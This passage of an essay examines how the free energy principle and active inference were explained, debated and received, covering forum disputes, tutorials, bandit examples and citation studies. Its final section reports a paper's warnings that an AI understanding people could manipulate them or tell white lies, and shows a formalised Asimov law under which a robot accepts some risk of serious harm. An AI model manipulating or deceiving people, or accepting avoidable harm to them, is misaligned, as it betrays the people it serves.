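When the same reader asked Byrnes whether a valid result would change his mind about active inference in the cortex, he said it would not. He regards the cortex as an elaborate learning machine, and he compared studying loose neurons to taking a car apart, shaking the pieces in a dumpster and seeing whether it can drive. If the two kinds of stimulation did have different effects, he would guess that the cells were responding to the waveforms and not to their predictability. This is possible because the signals also differed in frequency and duration. Kagan and colleagues mention that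 the faster stimulation might have stabilised connections between neurons. They called their findings supportive of active inference but "not conclusive", and reported no robust learning from one day to the next.

Byrnes also objected that people often enjoy being confused, for example by stage magic. Defenders of the FEP tend to fall back on the technical meaning of surprise, as they do with the dark room. He argued that they could not then cite DishBrain as evidence, since it was supposed to show neurons avoiding unpredictable input as such. His argument goes a little too far, because unpredictable input and hunger can both add to an agent's surprise. But DishBrain would then test only the contribution of unpredictable input, and would not help explain why an animal expects to be fed.

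Leventov did not depend on the experiment either. He called it a reply to a "niche" argument and said that his other points would stand if it failed. The disagreement over how much a peer-reviewed result is worth was real, but it also put the commenter off reading the rest of Leventov's case, even though neither of them relied on the study.

### Courtesy and bluntness

Journal commentary can be so polite that an outsider has trouble telling how much the writers disagree. In their comment on Aguilera and colleagues' critique, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel are "delighted" to take part, describe the dialogue as "friendly and productive", and call their opponents "absolutely correct" on more than one point. They also say that one of the critique's two main claims rests on a mistake and that its results do not undermine the FEP. Byrnes, by contrast, makes his opinion obvious, announcing "let the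 rant begin" and referring throughout to the "galaxy-brain" way of thinking, internet slang for an idea too clever to be sensible. But a free-energy researcher might well stop reading at the first use of that label, and Leventov objected to it.

The contrast does not always hold. The letters about DishBrain in the journal *Neuron* were quite sharp. Balci and colleagues wrote that the paper had provoked a widespread and legitimate negative reaction among scientists. Their letter has thirty names on it, although they declare that two people wrote it and the others were "signers" who commented on the draft. It came out less than three months after the issue date of the paper it criticised, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that academics are slow and won't criticise misleading work.

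The reply from Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, was no gentler. It said the letter might be described as "polemic" and accused it of equivocation and other fallacies. It classed under 9% of the response to their work as negative, including people worried about the creation of zombies. Kagan and colleagues explained that they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense, and the original paper does define it, as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Someone who saw only the title would have assumed much more. They suggested that future papers include glossaries, which would help only people who open the paper.

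Forum discussion could also be courteous. Byrnes thanked Beck repeatedly and told him to feel free to stop responding if he was busy. The commenter who had looked into DishBrain was harsher, dismissing Leventov's account of goals as "obscurantism". Leventov asked which part was obscure so that he could make it clearer. The commenter went back to discussing DishBrain without identifying one, so Leventov could not use the criticism to improve his account.

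Format probably affected understanding more than manners did. The journal allowed each letter seven references, and Kagan and colleagues said this kept them from setting out the literature behind their terms. Leventov could list about twenty works under his reply, and Byrnes could keep rephrasing his question about the thermostat until he got a direct answer.

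## Whether clearer explanations brought readers

If difficult writing kept people away from the free-energy principle, clearer writing should have brought some of them in. Since 2017, FEP researchers have tried several times to explain the principle more clearly. Together, these attempts addressed the vocabulary, the derivation and the shortage of worked examples.

### What the newer texts made easier

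Buckley and colleagues tried to present one widely used version of the theory in a single article, because earlier papers had developed it in stages and in varying notations. They wrote "surprisal" because, they said, "surprise" had caused much confusion, and "informational free energy" to distinguish the quantity from thermodynamic free energy. Most of their derivations start with one variable before moving to many. They also described a simple simulated agent in full. Earlier simulations had often relied on ready-made toolboxes, which Buckley and colleagues said had "perhaps clouded a fuller understanding".

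They also introduced new names, calling the belief q the "recognition density", or R-density, and the generative model the G-density. A reader who learned the theory from them had to translate again to read Friston's papers. A glossary helps with this. The Active Inference Institute's *Active Inference Ontology* offers plain definitions, versions in 13 languages, and examples of correct and incorrect use. The incorrect examples may be the most useful part for a word like "surprise", since readers given only a definition may still fall back on the meaning they already know.

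By 2021 there were good tutorials on active inference, but Millidge and colleagues found few detailed ones on the central claims of the FEP itself, and thought this had often made productive discussion difficult. Their walkthrough requires only linear algebra, probability and basic differential equations, and derives each result explicitly. They discussed the disputed assumptions in footnotes and a long appendix so that the main text could show the principle "in its best possible light". They told critical readers to consult the appendix, but anyone who skipped it would have missed most of the discussion of possible flaws. The walkthrough also dated quickly, because it follows Friston's 2019 monograph and the version of the principle based on paths came out a year after the walkthrough.

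"The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple" opens with an admission by Friston and colleagues that the principle is known for being difficult, which they find ironic because it is so simple that it is almost tautological. The style is conversational, and footnotes answer common questions, such as why the flow does not depend on time. But the first equation is a stochastic differential equation, followed by the Fokker–Planck equation and a path integral. This is simpler for a physicist, but Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, would probably have got stuck about as early as before.

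Textbooks and software focused on building models. The main textbook came out in 2022. The *Karl J. Friston* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists pymdp, a Python library for active inference, under the same year and a Julia counterpart under 2024. Sanjeev Namjoshi wrote another textbook, *Fundamentals of Active Inference* (2026), for engineers. The Active Inference Institute planned a reading group on it from March 2026, and the group was still meeting weekly in May.

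### The notebook that jamii wanted

In 2018 jamii offered to return to the theory if someone produced a Python notebook that solved a standard problem such as the multi-armed bandit. Buckley and colleagues had published a complete worked agent in 2017, but it regulates a temperature rather than choosing between slot machines. The pymdp library handles such choices. Its developers, who included Friston and Beren Millidge, posted a paper about it in January 2022, nearly four years after jamii's comment. From then on, anyone who knew some Python could have written the notebook without building the method from scratch.

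A project in the Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* closely matches the request. Armanjot Kaur compared an active-inference agent with two standard bandit strategies, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, with both fixed and changing payout rates. Epsilon-greedy usually plays the slot machine with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. Kaur measured total reward, adaptability, and regret, which is how much an agent loses by not always playing the best machine. The newsletter reports that Kaur finished the experiments, but not which agent did best. This was probably not the first such comparison.

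A small bandit problem shows something that verbal accounts of the theory can leave vague. Suppose a gambler has one play left and knows that machine A pays out 60% of the time. Machine B is equally likely to be one that pays out 30% of the time or one that pays out 80%, so its average is 55%. A gambler who only wants to win should play A, because anything learned from the last play comes too late to use.

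An active-inference agent also counts the information it expects to gain. Playing B would give it about 0.133 nats about which kind of machine B is, and playing A would give it none. A's advantage is 0.05 times the logarithm of the odds by which its prior preferences favour winning over losing, so the agent plays B unless those odds exceed about 14 to 1. Thompson sampling also ignores that the game is ending, and would play B half the time.

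With a notebook, jamii could have found this in an afternoon. They might have decided that a preference for information is useful in a long game, or objected that the theory does not specify what the odds should be. Either reaction would have been about the theory itself, which jamii never got far enough to judge.

It is hard to tell whether the new material changed interest on the forums, because there seems to be no count of posts about active inference before and after 2022. A year after the textbook and the library appeared, people arguing over Steven Byrnes's post were still asking for a useful result and a plain statement of the theorem.

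New users did come from elsewhere. According to the Active Inference Institute, the self-driving car company Waymo advertised for a safety researcher, preferably with experience in active-inference modelling. Two of the Institute's interns reached an international science fair for school students with a drone-navigation project that had begun as an active-inference prototype. However, newsletters tend to report successes, and the literature was growing quickly before most of the tutorials and software existed, so we can't tell how many new users they brought in.

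### A sceptic with good tutors

Byrnes is the best-documented example of someone who had plenty of help and still rejected the theory. In a note added to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* in May 2023, he says his knowledge comes mainly from five books, along with blog posts and a number of papers, some by Friston. The books are Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, Jakob Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind*, Mark Solms's *The Hidden Spring*, Lisa Feldman Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made* and Anil Seth's *Being You*. He also thanks Eli Sennesh and Beren Millidge for "patiently trying (and perhaps failing)" to explain the FEP to him. Both were well placed to explain it, since Sennesh had learned to use the theory from the original papers and Millidge co-wrote both the 2021 walkthrough and the paper on pymdp.

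Byrnes seems to have understood the main point he was rejecting. Friston and colleagues ask whether a description like the FEP is useful and reply that "in itself, the answer is probably no". Crediting Millidge, they also suggest an analogy with Noether's theorem, a tautology that Byrnes did find useful. His objection that he had not seen the FEP prove useful therefore still holds after a restatement that Friston could largely accept.

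He also learned a good deal from his reading. He accepts that the cortex learns from prediction errors, an idea he considers uncontroversial and much older than the FEP, and that its generative model includes people's own actions. The explanations had worked well enough for him to keep these ideas and drop the principle.

This is only one case, and an imperfect test. The five books are for general readers and philosophers, and Byrnes does not say whether he worked through any of the mathematical tutorials. He wrote that he had yet to see anyone deal with his later objection about wanting and expecting, "at least, not in a way that makes any sense to me". He may have found a flaw in the theory, or there may be an answer that he could not follow.

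A later commenter on the same post stayed away for a reason that clearer explanations would not have addressed. They summarised the case for using the FEP to define agents, including its comparison with set theory, and thought some parts of the programme worth pursuing separately. But they now expected advanced AI to arrive sooner, and so considered mathematical formalisation mostly unhelpful for AI safety. That objection applies equally to much of agent foundations.

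Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set out on the Alignment Forum in 2020, is a useful comparison because it is a difficult theory from within alignment. It is meant for agents that can't assume the truth is among their hypotheses. Suppose the gardener from the first example, before looking at the grass, knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8. Leaving the vegetables alone could then be worth as little as 2, while watering them is worth 5 in any case. An infra-Bayesian gardener waters them because that choice has the better worst case.

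The full theory is much harder than this example and uses a lot of advanced mathematics, but at least a few forum members persisted and wrote simpler introductions to it. They had some advantages over readers of Friston, since agent-foundations researchers already wanted a solution to the problem the theory addresses and could question its authors in the comments. This suggests that people will put up with difficulty when they expect the result to matter to them, but the introductions don't show how many readers gave up.

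### Equations, jargon and citations

Other fields offer larger samples, although researchers have mostly had to use citations as a stand-in for reading. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, then looked up each paper's citations in 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. Equations in an appendix made no difference. Citations from theoretical papers did not fall with more equations, and may even have been higher for long, equation-heavy papers.

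On these figures, a mathematical FEP paper could do well among theorists while losing most other readers. But Fawcett and Higginson found only a correlation, which could have other causes. James Gibbons repeated the analysis in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater* (2012), allowing the effect to differ between journals. In one of the three journals, *The American Naturalist*, papers with denser equations were cited more. He also pointed out that biologists might cite equation-heavy papers less because they find the papers hard to follow or because they are less interested in theory. Citations can't distinguish between these explanations without an independent measure of how theoretical a paper is. The same two explanations could apply if alignment theorists rarely cite Friston.

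Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed the readers and also argued that taking out the mathematics has a drawback. They had once described a model of malaria immunity entirely in analogies and later could not turn it into a formal description, which made it "essentially useless" for further research. Someone who knows the FEP only from popular books may similarly be able to repeat the idea but not work out what follows from it.

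Fawcett and Higginson also wanted to keep equations. In their *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane* (2012), they asked for more explanation and proposed leaving the equations that express a model's assumptions in the main text while moving the intermediate steps to an appendix. By that standard, Friston's 2013 paper should have spelled out its assumption about q.

Physicists seem to mind equations less. *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015) plotted citations against equations for the first 1,000 articles in each of two volumes of *Physical Review Letters* and found no clear effect. *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (Higginson and Fawcett, 2016) ran a regression on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (Kollmer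 and colleagues, 2016) argued that the data were too noisy to show a trend. Even if the 6% is real, it is much smaller than the figure for biologists, as one would expect if training matters.

Studies of jargon have the same weakness. *Jargon in Science* describes how the biologists Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola collected 21,486 papers on caves, a subject that anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists all write about in their own terms. According to Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, the two biologists built their list of jargon from the glossaries of cave encyclopedias. Papers with more of these terms in the title and abstract had fewer citations. Matching words against such a list can identify "econiche" as jargon, but if the list included "surprise", everyday uses of the word would be counted along with technical ones.

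Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, got round this problem by using a language model to sort the uses of common words in 12 million abstracts into separate senses. They could then measure two kinds of jargon, both specialist words and ordinary words with specialist senses. They compared each kind with the number of citations a paper received within five years, and with a score for how widely those citations were spread across fields. The score is higher when more subfields cite the paper, when the citations are divided more evenly among them, and when the subfields are less alike.

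Papers with more specialist words tended to have a narrower spread of citations in all 19 fields, and those with more specialist senses of words did in 13. The results for total citations were mixed, but in psychology both kinds of jargon were associated with more citations overall and a narrower spread. We might expect this pattern if FEP papers appealed to people who already knew the vocabulary and put off outsiders, although Lucy and colleagues did not study the FEP and stress that their results are not causal. They also looked only at abstracts, and the hardest parts of the FEP papers come later.

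Clearer writing doesn't always go with more citations. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* compared common advice on writing abstracts with citation records. Half of the suggestions, including those about brevity and clarity, were associated with significantly fewer citations. Veresoglou and Agathokleous's *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology* found a link between language norms and how often reviews are cited, but acknowledged that the cause might be something else, since no experiment had varied the writing. For the FEP, such an experiment could give similar readers either the 2013 derivation or the 2021 walkthrough and ask them to restate the argument. This would show whether the walkthrough improved understanding, but not whether anyone would have chosen to read it.

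### Alignment in a free-energy paper

There have been some signs since 2024 that people in each field read about the other's subject. The 2025 LessWrong post that defended "prediction" worked carefully through how active inference handles desire. Friston's list of publications on dblp includes a 2025 preprint that applies active inference to AI governance. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to connect the two fields. Friston is a co-author, and a whole section is about alignment. It refers readers to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two well-known books on the risks of advanced AI that an author could know without having read the forums.

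Da Costa and colleagues propose that an AI system should learn other agents' models of the world. These models include preferences, so a system that infers someone's model also learns what that person wants and can act to bring it about. They admit that the ability to represent agents with different models "remains to be developed". They also warn that understanding people does not make a system benevolent, since it could use that knowledge to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent system might tell white lies.

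Da Costa and colleagues' definition of harm repeats the earlier problem with vocabulary. They define an agent's well-being as the log probability of its data under its own model, and harm as the negative of this, which makes harm the same quantity as surprise. They have in mind a model that already includes what the agent wants. The gardener's model of the weather does not, so applying the definition to it gives 0.892 nats of harm for wet grass and only 0.528 for dry grass, even though a gardener whose vegetables need water would be glad of the rain. A newcomer who had learned that surprise has nothing to do with feelings might well be puzzled to find harm defined as surprise.

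As an example, they write a formula for a version of Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the formula, the robot has a preferred probability distribution over a person's harm, with low harm more probable than high harm. It chooses actions that bring the predicted distribution close to the preferred one and reduce its uncertainty about how the person is doing. They note that Asimov used his laws to explore how simple rules fail, and they also suggest refinements.

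A reader who has followed the translation between utilities and probabilities can work out what this robot would do. Suppose there are only two outcomes, no harm and serious harm, with preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that all the robot's actions leave the same amount of uncertainty. An action that is certain to cause no harm has a divergence of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. An action with a 10% chance of serious harm matches the preferred distribution exactly, so its divergence is zero, and the robot chooses it. Lowering the preferred probability of serious harm to 0.001 greatly shrinks the effect, but the robot still prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm to no chance. The cause is the same entropy term that occasionally gave Bird Concept's apple-lover an orange.
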